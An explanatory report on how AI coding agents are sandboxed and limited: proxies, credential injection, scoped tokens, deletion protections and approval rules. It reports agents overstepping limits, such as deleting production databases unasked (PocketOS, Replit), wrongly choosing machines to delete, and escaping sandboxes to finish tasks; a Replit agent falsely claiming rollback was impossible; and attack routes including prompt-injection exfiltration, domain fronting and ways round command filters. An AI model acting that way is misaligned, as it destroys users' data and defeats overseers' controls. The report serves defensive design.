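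Codex uses Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap with seccomp on Linux. The Linux sandbox changed recently. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (February 2026) lists Landlock and seccomp, while the current manual keeps Landlock as a fallback. On Windows, Codex at first had no sandbox. According to Wiesen's *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, users had to approve nearly every command, including reads, or give the agent full access. OpenAI then built a Windows sandbox that can run commands under separate user accounts with few privileges and block their network traffic with firewall rules.

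OpenAI is replacing the three modes with permission profiles, which can set rules for individual paths. A profile might make the workspace writable but hide every `.env` file in it. OpenAI's *Permissions* states that Codex refuses to run a command if the system can't enforce the chosen profile.

The cloud version of Codex runs in containers on OpenAI's servers. A setup phase downloads the software the project needs, and the agent then works offline unless the user has allowed internet access.

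### Claude Code's sandboxed shell

Claude Code's sandbox is off until the user or an administrator turns it on. It restricts the shell commands Claude runs, using Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. By default, these commands can write to the working directory and a temporary folder. They can read almost the whole computer, including files that contain passwords, but can connect only to approved internet addresses.

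With these limits in place, Claude Code can run most shell commands without asking first. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that the sandbox cut approval prompts by 84% in the company's internal use. The figure measures convenience more directly than safety. Some of the removed prompts were for commands that could do little harm outside the project. Others would have let the user stop a bad change inside it, since a sandboxed command can delete project files without asking, even when the user has chosen to approve every edit. The figure also doesn't show whether people read the remaining prompts more carefully.

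The sandbox also stops commands from changing files that could give them more access later, including Claude Code's settings, the shell's start-up files in the project and the repository's Git hooks. Unlike Codex, Claude Code lets an agent in a worktree write to the shared `.git` directory, except for its hooks and configuration, so the agent can commit.

Bubblewrap can only protect a path that exists. If a protected settings file is missing, Claude Code creates an empty read-only one and removes it when the command finishes. If the session crashes first, the empty file remains, and Claude Code may later be unable to save the user's settings.

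Anthropic lists several ways in which work can still happen outside the sandbox:

- Claude's own tools for reading and editing files follow permission rules instead. A sandbox rule that hides a file from shell commands doesn't hide it from the reading tool.
- Tools connected through the Model Context Protocol run with the user's full access, as do hooks, which in Claude Code are commands that run automatically at set points in a session.
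- If the sandbox blocks a command, Claude may ask to run it again without the sandbox. If the user has already approved that kind of command in general, the second attempt needs no new approval.
- If the sandbox can't start, for example because bubblewrap is missing, Claude Code runs commands without it unless a setting forbids this.

Some tools, such as Docker, don't work inside the sandbox at all. Most database clients can't connect from inside it, so the migration in the renaming task would probably fail there. The user can exempt such a tool, but it then runs with full access.

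For unattended work, Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* recommends running all of Claude Code inside a boundary, including its file tools, hooks and connected services. The boundary can be a container, a virtual machine or Anthropic's sandbox runtime, which applies the same Seatbelt or bubblewrap limits to the entire program. The sandboxed shell can still run inside this boundary as a second layer.

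### Claude Cowork's virtual machine

Claude Cowork is Anthropic's agent for general office work. Many of its users have never written a shell command and can't be expected to judge whether one is safe, so Anthropic chose a boundary that doesn't depend on their judgement. Cowork runs code in a virtual machine on the user's computer, with its own Linux kernel, files and processes. The virtual machine can access only two of the user's folders, the one the user selects and one that holds Claude's settings. Login credentials stay outside it.

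The user can make a folder read-only, writable, or writable without permission to delete. The last option prevents accidental deletion, but a program can usually still overwrite a file's contents.

In the first version, the agent loop also ran inside the virtual machine. Claude worked as an ordinary Linux user, and no program outside the machine could allow it to run a command on the host. This was stricter than Claude Code, where a process outside the sandbox determines whether each command must run inside it. A persuasive injected instruction or a tired user's click can lead that process to let a command run outside the sandbox.

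In the strict design, if the virtual machine failed to start, no agent was available to explain the problem or help fix it. Anthropic moved the agent loop to the host and left code execution in the virtual machine, so Claude can now respond when the virtual machine crashes.

It also moved the local services that Cowork connects to through the Model Context Protocol out of the virtual machine. They had been difficult to audit there and tended to break when the virtual machine was updated. Some needed access to programs on the host, such as databases, and could not have worked inside it.

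Anthropic considers moving the loop from the virtual machine to the host a minimal loss of security, because the virtual machine still limits which files and network addresses the agent's code can reach. That is reasonable for code the agent writes, but a flaw in the loop could now do more damage because the loop runs on the host. The virtual machine also no longer limits the connected services, which have whatever access the user or administrator gives them.

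### Damage inside the shared folder

The agent usually needs write access to the project folder, which leaves the files in it exposed. Docker says that when the folder is shared directly, there is no boundary between the agent's edits and the host's files.

Limiting which folders a virtual machine can access still helps. A virtual machine with access only to the mirror would probably have saved the 48,218 files that an agent deleted through junctions, because the working project would not have existed inside it. Claude Code's shell sandbox didn't help because it doesn't run directly on Windows.

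Even if the shared folder is chosen narrowly, a hard link inside it can give the agent access to a file that also has a name outside the folder, because Docker checks the path the agent uses and does not detect the file's other name.

Files in the project can also carry an attack out of the sandbox. An agent, or a malicious package that it installs, could change:

- the `Makefile` or another build file, which runs at the next build;
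- a Git hook, which runs at the next commit and doesn't appear in `git diff`;
- the editor's task settings, which may run when somebody opens the project;
- the instructions for automated builds, which run on a server after a push.

The sandbox works as intended in each case. The harm comes later, when a developer runs the altered file with full privileges. Docker advises reviewing the files before running them, as one would review a pull request from an untrusted stranger.

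Docker also offers a mode that shares the host's repository read-only and has the agent work on a private clone inside the virtual machine. The developer then fetches the agent's commits and decides whether to merge them. The agent can't change or delete the original files, but it can still read them, including a Git-ignored `.env` file that contains passwords.

### Settings that take effect before the user agrees

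A sandbox can't contain something that runs before it starts or outside it. When a developer opens an unfamiliar project, Claude Code asks whether to trust the folder. Earlier versions read the project's settings before asking, so an attacker could add a settings file with a hook that would run as soon as the developer started Claude Code there.

Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of vulnerabilities in which code ran before the user had agreed to anything. It fixed them by making the program wait for the user's answer before reading or running anything from the project's configuration. Running the whole program inside a virtual machine would also have limited the damage, because the code could then have reached only what the virtual machine could reach.

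The same kind of file can cause trouble in a later session. If a sandboxed agent can write to Claude Code's settings, it can add a hook that runs outside the sandbox at the next launch. The sandbox runtime blocks writes to some of these files, but on Linux it lists them when the session starts, so it misses any in a repository that the agent clones later. Anthropic recommends inspecting anything that an unattended session has created.

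### Escapes and blind spots

Sandboxes can also fail to contain a model. Anthropic reports that Claude models have escaped a sandbox to finish a task, with no attacker involved. Prasakis mentions a 2026 incident in which OpenAI models left their test sandbox.

Anthropic found hypervisors, seccomp and gVisor dependable in its own products, while a network filter it had written itself let data out. It attributes the difference to the years of attacks that the older tools have survived. This is a reason to build sandboxes from widely used parts and to review the connections between them most carefully.

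Isolation also makes problems harder to notice. Many companies install monitoring software on employees' computers to look for suspicious programs and file access. This software can usually track commands in a process sandbox because they still run as ordinary processes on the host. With Cowork, it can detect the virtual machine but not what happens inside it.

Security teams raised this with Anthropic when they evaluated Cowork. Administrators can now collect logs of Cowork's activity after the fact, but Anthropic concedes that these don't replace live monitoring. Codex can also export logs, though OpenAI leaves the export off by default. When Codex has no network access, the logs can't reach the customer's collector unless someone makes an exception for it.

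## Network access, credentials and live databases

The agent in the renaming task can rename the column in the production database even if it works inside a flawless microVM that shares only the project folder. The database runs on another machine and accepts commands over the network from any program that logs in with a valid password. If the project's `.env` file holds the address and password, the migration script logs in and sends `ALTER TABLE customers RENAME COLUMN surname TO family_name`. The file limits don't block this because no file outside the project folder changes.

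To damage a remote system, an agent needs a network route to it and a credential (a password, key or token) that the system accepts. Removing either one prevents the damage. Developers can rarely remove either completely, because agents have to download packages and push code, so most products try to restrict both.

### Denying outbound traffic by default

The usual arrangement blocks every outbound connection except those that go through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that forwards requests to approved domains and refuses the rest. In Claude Code's sandbox, as Anthropic documents it, a package download goes like this:

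1. The agent runs `npm install`, which needs a file from `registry.npmjs.org`. The command has no direct route to the internet.
2. Environment variables tell npm where to find the proxy, and npm asks the proxy to connect to that domain.
3. The proxy checks its list of allowed domains. The list starts empty, so the first request for a domain normally goes to the user for approval.
4. The proxy looks up the domain's address. It refuses to connect if the address belongs to the user's own machine or to the internal service that supplies cloud servers with credentials.
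5. The proxy opens the connection and relays the encrypted traffic without reading it.

Programs that ignore those environment variables can't connect, so most database clients fail inside the sandbox. Anthropic's documented workaround is to exempt one script from the sandbox and have Claude Code ask before each run. If the script is in the project folder, Claude can edit it between runs, so the user has to read it before each approval.

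Codex has separate settings for enabling network access and filtering it. According to OpenAI, a developer who sets `network_access = true` gets unrestricted outbound access unless the `network_proxy` feature, which is off by default, is also on. Someone who only wanted the tests to download a package has then also opened a route to the production database. With the proxy on, commands can reach only the outside domains the developer has allowed. Private network addresses, where companies often keep their databases, stay blocked unless the developer makes an exception.

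OpenAI (2026) sorts domains into three groups when its own staff use Codex. Codex can reach expected domains freely, needs approval for unfamiliar ones, and can never reach a few banned ones, such as `pastebin.com`, a site for posting text publicly. GitHub puts its Copilot coding agent behind a firewall with a recommended list of allowed domains. If the firewall blocks a request while the agent is preparing a pull request, a warning in the pull request shows the reviewer what the agent tried to contact.

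### An allowed domain allows everything on it

Claude Cowork has to contact Anthropic's servers to work, so its proxy always allowed `api.anthropic.com`. An outside party showed Anthropic that an attacker could use this to steal data. A malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and an access key for the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and uploaded them to the attacker's account through Anthropic's file storage service. The proxy let the upload through because the destination was on its list of allowed domains.

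Anthropic now recommends treating each entry on the allowlist as a grant of capability, because allowing a domain lets the agent, and anyone who manages to steer it, use every function on that domain. It had previously thought of the list as a filter on destinations. Cowork needed `api.anthropic.com` to run the model, but the same entry also permitted file uploads to any account.

The fix was a second proxy, inside the virtual machine, that reads requests to Anthropic's servers and forwards only those with the session's own token, so a request with an attacker's key fails. The check has to happen there because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's.

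Products' default lists of allowed domains are often broad. Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments* gives the list for Claude Code's cloud sessions, which run on Anthropic's servers. The list includes `*.amazonaws.com` and `*.googleapis.com`, which cover every subdomain of those Amazon and Google cloud domains. Anyone can rent storage from Amazon under `amazonaws.com`, so a misled agent could upload the shop's code to a stranger's account there, unless the content filter in Anthropic's proxy caught it. Docker warns of the same risk in allowing `github.com`, where any user can post content.

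A program can also use domain fronting to hide its destination from a proxy that reads only domain names. The program names an allowed domain in the visible part of its request and a different one in the encrypted part. If the same hosting company serves both domains, its servers may forward the request to the hidden one. A proxy can detect this only if it decrypts the traffic.

A proxy built for one service can set finer limits than a domain list. Anthropic's cloud sessions send all GitHub traffic through a dedicated proxy that permits pushes only to the session's current working branch. An agent working on `rename-surname` can push to that branch but not to `main`, even though both are on the same domain. The session's domain list doesn't apply to connectors, which link Claude to outside services through the Model Context Protocol, because their traffic travels through Anthropic's servers.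 An agent with a database connector could therefore change that database even if its domain isn't on the list.

### Codex cloud's two phases

The cloud version of Codex installs a project's packages before the agent starts, so the agent can work offline. According to OpenAI's *Cloud environments*, Codex first creates a container with the project's code and runs the developer's setup scripts, which download and install whatever the project needs. It then removes the stored secrets, cuts off the internet and starts the agent. When the agent has finished editing and testing the code, the user gets a diff and can open a pull request.

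| | Setup phase | Agent phase |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the commands | The developer, in a script written beforehand | The model |
| Internet access | Full | Off, unless the user enables it |
| Secrets, such as the password to a private package registry | Available | Removed |
| Ordinary environment variables | Available | Available |

Secrets and internet access are available only before the model starts choosing commands. If a README contains a prompt injection, the model therefore has no stored secrets to steal and no internet connection through which to send them.

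People are likely to make mistakes with the last row of the table. If a developer saves the database password as an ordinary environment variable, the agent can read it for the whole task. A setup script can also undo the removal of secrets by writing one to disk. OpenAI suggests adding variables to `~/.bashrc` to carry them over into the agent phase, and a secret saved that way would carry over too. Codex keeps a copy of the prepared container for up to 12 hours, and on business plans everyone with access to the environment shares that copy, so the secret could end up in colleagues' tasks.

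The two phases also don't protect against a malicious package. Installing a package often runs its code, and during setup that code can access both the secrets and the internet.

Some tasks need the internet after setup, and OpenAI's *Agent internet access* explains how to allow limited access. The user can restrict the agent to chosen domains and to `GET`, `HEAD` and `OPTIONS` requests, which ask for information rather than submit it. OpenAI gives the example of a bug report containing a script that sends the project's latest commit to an outside site. An agent that runs the script to reproduce the bug leaks the commit. Restricting request types would block this script because it uses `POST`, but an attacker could rewrite it to put a small amount of data in the address of a `GET` request.

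### Credentials the agent can use but not read

In February 2026 a researcher at Anthropic tested the company's own staff by emailing an employee a ready-made prompt and getting them to run it in Claude Code. Among routine setup steps, the prompt asked Claude to read the employee's Amazon cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the instruction came from the user, the defences that look for suspicious instructions in web pages and files did not catch it. Anthropic concluded that only limits on outbound traffic and on which files Claude could read would have stopped the attack.

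Claude Code's sandbox has no built-in list of credential files to hide, so users have to name the ones they want protected. Hiding a key also breaks every tool that needs it. Credential injection avoids this by letting a program use a key that it can't read. Docker's *Credentials* describes one version:

1. The developer stores the real GitHub token in the operating system's password store, outside the sandbox.
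2. Inside the sandbox, the variable `GH_TOKEN` contains only a placeholder, such as `proxy-managed`.
3. The agent's tool sends a request to GitHub through the proxy.
4. The proxy recognises the domain, replaces the login header with one that contains the real token, and forwards the request.

If an attacker persuades the agent to print or send its token, the attacker gets the text `proxy-managed`.

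For encrypted traffic, the proxy must decrypt each request, insert the key and encrypt the request again, which works only if programs in the sandbox trust the proxy's certificate. If the developer forgets to set up decryption in Claude Code's version, the server receives the placeholder and the login fails, but the real key isn't exposed. Leaving out the list of hosts that may receive the key is riskier because the proxy then inserts the real key into requests to every allowed domain. An attacker who can read requests to any of those domains could collect the key.

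Most database connections don't use the web protocols that these proxies can handle. For such services, Anthropic suggests a custom tool that passes the agent's query to a program outside the sandbox, which logs in and runs the query. When Anthropic rebuilt Managed Agents, its hosted service for long-running agents, it also moved the tokens for connected services to a vault outside the sandbox. According to Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, the first version kept credentials in the container where Claude's code ran, so a prompt injection only had to get Claude to read its own environment.

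Storing a secret in a vault does little to protect it if the system then copies it into an environment variable. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* warns that any code the agent writes can read it there.

Credential injection prevents theft of a key but not its misuse. A proxy that adds an administrator's token to every request will also add it to a request to delete the database.

### Tokens that do less and expire sooner

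A narrow token limits what the agent can do, for example by covering only one project, permitting only reading, or expiring after an hour. In Claude Cowork, the virtual machine gets a token with reduced permissions for each session, and that token can be cancelled without logging the user out. A short lifetime mainly helps against leaks, since a stolen token soon stops working, but it doesn't prevent mistakes while the token is valid.

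Anthropic doubts that narrowly scoped tokens are enough by themselves. Whoever chooses the permissions has to predict what a model could do with them, and that prediction may be wrong for the next model, so Anthropic moved the tokens out of the model's reach. But an agent that deploys code still needs to use some credential, wherever it is kept, and that credential's permissions determine how much damage the agent can do.

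### PocketOS, April 2026

On 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle records. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published a long account the next day, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The hosting company, Railway, replied in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The two accounts agree on the main events but differ on the token and the backups.

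The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the service for testing. It ran into a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a Railway volume, the virtual disk that holds a database's files. Nobody had asked it to delete anything. It searched for a token and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created that token to add and remove custom web domains. The agent used it to send Railway a single `volumeDelete` request. Railway's API required no confirmation and deleted the volume in nine seconds.

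When asked to explain the deletion, the agent answered that it had guessed only staging would be affected and hadn't checked whether other environments shared the volume. A model's explanation after the fact is a reconstruction, so it is weak evidence about the cause, but this one fits the rest of the account. The agent also listed written rules it had broken, including one against running destructive Git commands that the user hadn't requested. Those rules were text in its prompt and did not limit its access.

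Crane had no idea that the token could delete a volume. He wrote that Railway's tokens couldn't be limited by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab lists several levels:

- an account token covers everything in the account;
- a workspace token covers one team's workspace;
- a project token covers one project, or one environment within it;
- a login through the browser gives an outside application only the permissions the user selects.

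Crane's token was the broadest kind, an account token. Abdelwahab concedes that the page for creating tokens didn't make the choice clear and that the easiest path gave more access than the work needed. Crane was wrong about environments, but his point about operations was fair, because none of the three token types on Railway's list is limited to a single kind of action, such as managing domains.

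The backups seemed to be gone too. According to Railway's documentation, wiping a volume deletes its backups, and the newest copy Crane could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers came to collect cars from rental companies that no longer had their bookings. Crane spent the day helping those companies rebuild reservations from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data.

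Railway was able to recover the data. It keeps disaster backups at another site, whether or not the customer has set up backups. Abdelwahab adds that the deletion had made the customer's own backups look unavailable in the interface, and doesn't specify which copy Railway used. Tom's Hardware (2026) quotes a post by Crane, dated 27 April, announcing the recovery, and Abdelwahab writes that the customer got all of the data back. In 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (2026), both Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, say the restoration took 30 minutes. Those 30 minutes began when Cooper contacted Crane, so the companies that depended on PocketOS were without their recent records for far longer. Railway has since added a delay to deletions requested by programs.

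A domain filter would have blocked the request if Railway hadn't been on its allowlist, but an agent working on a Railway staging environment might well need access to Railway. This case calls for a project token limited to staging, which Railway already offered, with the domain token stored where the agent couldn't read it. With only the staging token, the agent could still have wrecked the staging environment, but a request to delete the production volume should have failed.

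### Read-only database accounts

In a database, a narrow credential is a separate account (often called a role) with its own permissions. *Security and guardrails*, from the database maker Exasol, advises creating a dedicated account for an AI assistant instead of lending it an administrator's or a colleague's. In the PostgreSQL database system, `GRANT SELECT ON customers TO agent_reader` lets the account `agent_reader` read the `customers` table. If the account has no other permissions, the server will reject any attempt to rename a column or drop the table. The server checks the operation itself, so rewording the command or hiding it in a script doesn't get around the check.

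An agent with read-only access to a database can still leak private data. The database company Supabase offers agents a read-only mode and can confine them to one project, but Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* still ranks prompt injection as the main concern. Suppose a customer of the online shop types instructions for an AI into the delivery notes field. An agent that reads the notes might follow the instructions, look up other customers' addresses, and put them in a reply or a public bug report. The agent's database account should therefore have no access to tables and columns that the task doesn't need.

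These options help only if people find them. One Supabase user complained that the official Claude connector gave Claude write access to every project in the organisation, because the setup screens didn't offer the read-only mode that Supabase's own software supports.

### Separate databases, and Replit in July 2025

To test a migration, the agent needs a database it is allowed to damage, because a read-only account can't make the changes. In one of Anthropic's cloud sessions, it could start the installed copy of PostgreSQL, fill it with made-up customer records and run the rename repeatedly. The production password would stay with the deployment system, which runs the migration after somebody has approved and merged it.

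Replit hosts both a coding agent and the applications people build with it. It began separating the two databases automatically only after it had lost a customer's data. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was using Replit's agent to build an application around a database of business contacts. According to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, he had worked with the agent for nine days and had told it to freeze the code, but came back to find the database erased. The newsletter Leo's Lightbulbs reported that the database covered 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies.

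The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback (a return to an earlier saved state) was impossible because it had destroyed every version. Press accounts differ on who recovered the data. Fortune (2025) reported that Lemkin recovered it manually, while *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* credits Replit. Lemkin himself wrote on 18 July, in a post that LatestLY (2025) reproduces, that the agent was wrong and the rollback had worked. If he had believed the agent, he might have given up on data that could still be recovered.

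Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said on 20 July that an agent in development had deleted data from the production database, which was "unacceptable and should never be possible". In remarks quoted by The Stack, he said Replit had begun separating development and production databases automatically, was preparing staging environments, and could restore a whole project from backups with one click. Fortune reported that he also promised a mode in which users could plan with the agent without risking their live code, and NDTV (2025) reported that he promised a refund and an investigation.

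The freeze was an instruction to the model, so the agent's connection could still write to the live data. A separate development database would have prevented the loss, as long as the agent had no credential for the production one. PocketOS had a separate staging environment, but its agent found a token that also worked on production.

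## Destructive operations that are switched off by default

Replit's code freeze and the written rules that the PocketOS agent broke were instructions to models that still had delete access. In a stronger design, the agent can read, create and edit as usual, but an attempt to delete fails until someone with authority takes a separate step to allow it.

Programmers built most forms of this design to protect people from their own slips. A person who types the wrong command sees an error and reconsiders, but an agent may look for a way past the same error and carry on with the task. The value of each form therefore depends on who can take the extra step to enable the operation, because a step the agent can take alone works only as a warning.

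### Force flags

The command `git clean` deletes files that Git doesn't track and therefore can't restore. By default it stops with an error unless the caller adds `-f` (force) or asks for a dry run or an interactive session. The `-d` flag extends the deletion to whole directories, and `-x` extends it to ignored files, which often include `.env`.

The error message includes the missing flag, so an agent can add `-f` in its next call. It may not need the message, because `git clean -fdx` appears in many tutorials. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) lists a version of this command, along with `rm -rf`, `git reset --hard` and `push --force`, among those that a request as mild as "clean the folder" can lead to.

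Typed confirmations have the same weakness. Terraform, which creates and changes cloud resources to match a configuration file, normally requires the user to type `yes` before it applies a change, but the `-auto-approve` flag skips this step. Railway's API deleted the PocketOS volume without any confirmation, but a confirmation field would have helped only if the agent couldn't fill it in.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a case from the company's own staff in which a user authorised the model GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three remote virtual machines, which the card calls 1, 2 and 3. The model couldn't find those names where it looked, so it picked machines 5, 6 and 7 without asking, killed their running processes and force-removed worktrees. It later acknowledged that uncommitted work on machine 6 might be lost. Git normally refuses to remove a worktree that contains uncommitted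 work, but the model could override the refusal itself by using the force option. An effective safeguard would have limited the user's permission to the three named machines, so the model couldn't use it on any others.

Force flags still have some value. An agent that doesn't know a branch is unmerged will find out when `git branch -d` refuses to delete it. A force flag also makes a dangerous command easier for a reviewer to spot.

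### Protection settings on shared systems

A server-side setting can block a deletion no matter which program requests it. Terraform's `prevent_destroy` also blocks deletions, but it is a line in a configuration file rather than a setting on the server.

| Setting | What it blocks | Who can switch it off |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion protection in Amazon's RDS database service | Requests to delete the database server | Any account that may modify the database |
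| Delete lock in Microsoft Azure | Requests to delete the locked resource | Mainly owners and access administrators; ordinary contributors can't |
| Branch protection on GitHub | Deleting `main` or overwriting its history | Repository administrators |
| `prevent_destroy` in Terraform | Any Terraform plan that would destroy the resource | Anyone who can edit the configuration |

An agent with permission to modify an RDS database can turn off deletion protection in one request and delete the database in the next, so its account also needs an explicit ban on deletion. The Azure lock suits agents better because an agent with a contributor's account can create and delete other resources but cannot remove the lock.

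`prevent_destroy` is the easiest of these protections for a coding agent to get past, since editing the configuration may be its job. The agent can even remove the protection by accident. Suppose Anna asks it to tidy the online shop's Terraform file, and it renames the block `shop_db` to `customer_db`. Unless the agent also records the move, Terraform finds one block missing and another added, and plans to destroy the old database and create an empty one. Terraform no longer finds a `prevent_destroy` setting for `shop_db`, so it allows the plan. RDS deletion protection would still block the deletion, because Amazon checks it when the request arrives.

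These cloud settings protect the database server as a whole, but they don't stop `DROP TABLE customers`, because that command goes to the database software without passing through the cloud provider's deletion check.

### Permission to write but not to delete

Claude Cowork's option to make a folder writable without allowing deletion is hard to build because, on Linux and macOS, deleting a file changes the folder that lists it. A program that may add files to a folder can therefore normally remove them too, so the software that shares the folder has to intercept deletions separately. It also has to handle renaming, since moving a new file onto an old file's name erases the old one. Many editors save files this way, so banning all such moves would disrupt ordinary work. Code inside the virtual machine can't change this setting, because the host controls how the folder is shared.

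In PostgreSQL, an administrator can let an account add and update rows in `customers` without letting it delete any. The account can't drop the table either, unless it owns the table. But it could still destroy data by setting every `surname` to an empty string.

Ordinary permissions aren't enough for the renaming task, because PostgreSQL lets only a table's owner rename a column, and the owner can also drop the table. An administrator can block drops with an event trigger, a function that the database runs when a command changes its structure. If the trigger raises an error whenever a command drops a table or a column, the correct migration still succeeds, but the faulty one that deletes `surname` and creates an empty `family_name` fails. Only a superuser, the most powerful kind of account, can create an event trigger, and the table's owner can't switch it off. The trigger doesn't stop a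 `DELETE` that empties the table, so the database still needs other limits.

### Delayed deletion

Some services accept a deletion request immediately but carry it out later, as Railway now does for requests from programs. The delay offers no protection if the caller can skip it. Amazon's Secrets Manager, which stores passwords and keys, normally keeps a deleted secret for 7 to 30 days, but a caller can skip this wait with the flag `--force-delete-without-recovery`.

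Amazon's S3 storage service better separates recoverable deletion from permanent deletion. With versioning on, an ordinary deletion only hides a file behind a marker. Permanently erasing an old version requires a different permission, which a company can withhold from its agent.

Nobody can override the strictest protections until a set period ends. Once a company has turned on purge protection for an Azure key vault, no account can erase a deleted key before the retention period ends, and Microsoft can't either. A rule like this would also block deletions the company wants. For example, it could stop a shop from erasing a customer's details on request, so it suits encryption keys and backups better than other data.

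### Command rules and tool labels

Claude Code lets users write rules that allow a command, forbid it or require the user's approval, and forbidding rules take precedence over allowing ones. The rule `Bash(rm:*)` in the forbidden list blocks commands that begin with `rm`, but not `find . -delete` or a Python script that removes the same files. The filter failures that Zhong and colleagues collected suggest that commands often get past rules this way in practice. An organisation can put rules in managed settings, which individual users can't override, but the rules still match only the same commands.

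Tools connected through the Model Context Protocol can carry the labels `readOnlyHint`, which marks a tool that changes nothing, and `destructiveHint`, which marks one that may delete or overwrite data. If a tool has neither label, the protocol's defaults treat it as able to write and possibly destructive. According to OpenAI, Codex always asks for approval before calling a tool labelled destructive, even if it is also labelled read-only.

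A tool's author influences whether the user gets a prompt. A careless or malicious author can label a deletion tool read-only. Under the protocol, harnesses should not rely on labels from untrusted servers.

Even an accurate label can be too coarse. A tool called `run_sql` can count the shop's customers or drop the customer table, but it has only one label. If that label is "destructive", Anna has to approve every harmless query and will soon approve them without reading. A better design has one tool that runs queries through a read-only database account and another that runs migrations and stays switched off until a task needs it.

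### Denials that no instruction overrides

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most approval prompts with a classifier, a model that checks each tool call and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own systems. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains that some blocks are hard denials, which the classifier should never lift, even if the user asks. One example is the block on sending code or secrets to an outside service. To do it anyway, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Organisations can add their own hard denials, such as a ban on deleting production databases.

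This means only a person can enable the operation. A prompt injection that claims to speak for the user can't enable it, because a message from the user couldn't either. But the denial still depends on the classifier recognising the action, whereas the limits on a database account apply without a classifier.

Whether to allow most destructive commands depends on the circumstances, so Anthropic gives the classifier more context. Before a command such as `git reset --hard`, which discards uncommitted changes, the classifier receives the repository's current status so that it can check whether any work would be lost. If the classifier blocks three calls in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to prompting the user.

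### How exceptions become standing permission

Suppose Claude Code asks Anna for permission each time it runs the shop's tests with Python. After the tenth prompt she adds the rule `Bash(python:*)`. She meant to allow the tests, but the rule allows every command that begins with `python`, including a one-line program that deletes a folder or logs in to a database. The rule also stays in force after the task ends.

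Anthropic's figures for June 2026 suggest that Anna is typical:

- 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written at least one rule allowing shell commands, and the share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks.
- 5% had a rule that allowed any shell command at all, and another 43% had a rule for an interpreter such as Python or Node, which comes to much the same thing.
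- 62% had either clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command or used the mode that bypasses permission checks.
- 25% of interactive sessions started in that bypass mode.

Rules that let almost anything through are common, though it isn't clear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all users or only of those who had written a rule. If they are shares of all users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote one this broad. If they are shares of only those who had written a rule, about a quarter of all users wrote one this broad.

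The 62% is less informative because it counts someone who once gave `npm test` permanent approval together with someone who always turns checks off. The last figure is more worrying, although bypassing checks can be sensible inside a disposable virtual machine, and Anthropic doesn't separate those sessions from ones on an unprotected laptop. Anthropic published the numbers to explain why it was replacing prompts with auto mode, so it had an interest in showing that prompts work badly, but the numbers are still direct counts of what users did.

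Anthropic's auto mode suspends permission rules broad enough to allow arbitrary code to run, because they would let commands skip the classifier. The settings file doesn't change, and the rules apply again as soon as the user switches to another mode.

Users also turn off safe defaults because they get in the way. In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user explains that they had turned on Full Access because the sandboxed agent couldn't create files without running Python scripts. They later found about 240 GB missing from their D: drive. This is one person's account, but the motive is plausible. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes OpenAI's attempt at a compromise, in which a separate agent, instead of the user, decides whether to approve requests to cross the sandbox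 boundary.

A permission that expires would reduce the problem without adding another model. The Unix command `sudo`, which lets a user act as administrator, has long worked this way. After the user enters a password, it accepts further commands for a few minutes before requiring the password again. An agent's permission to delete could likewise expire when the task ends, and it could cover only one named target.

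### Training models to preserve other people's edits

OpenAI has also tried to make its models less likely to delete things. It found that Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across edits the user had made during the task. If Anna fixes a typo in `orders.py` while the agent is working on the same file, the agent may find a change it didn't make and restore the earlier version, which erases her fix.

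OpenAI trained GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released in November 2025, to leave a user's conflicting edits in place. During reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, a simulated user made such edits while the model worked, and the model earned a reward if it didn't undo them. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) reports the same training for GPT-5.2-Codex. With GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, OpenAI also instructed the model in Codex's command-line version to ask the user about conflicting edits before continuing.

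OpenAI built a test for this behaviour, and a higher score means the model more reliably avoided destroying the user's changes. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) and the GPT-5.6 card (July) report the scores.

| Model | April card | July card |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 | – |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.88 | – |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.86 | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 0.83 |
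| GPT-5.6 Terra (cheaper) | – | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (cheapest) | – | 0.73 |

The scores rose quickly and then slipped. One likely reason, which OpenAI mentions, is that it tested and deployed the earlier models with extra cautionary instructions but dropped these for GPT-5.6. It hoped that training alone would keep the models careful while letting them work more independently. If the scores are shares of test runs, GPT-5.5 destroyed the user's changes in 12% of runs and Sol in 17%. The test includes deliberate conflicts, so ordinary work should produce far fewer losses.

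A score based only on avoiding deletions can also be high for a model that does little of its task. When OpenAI counted only runs in which the model both kept the data and solved the task, GPT-5.5 and Sol tied at 0.44, Terra scored 0.37, and Luna scored 0.32.

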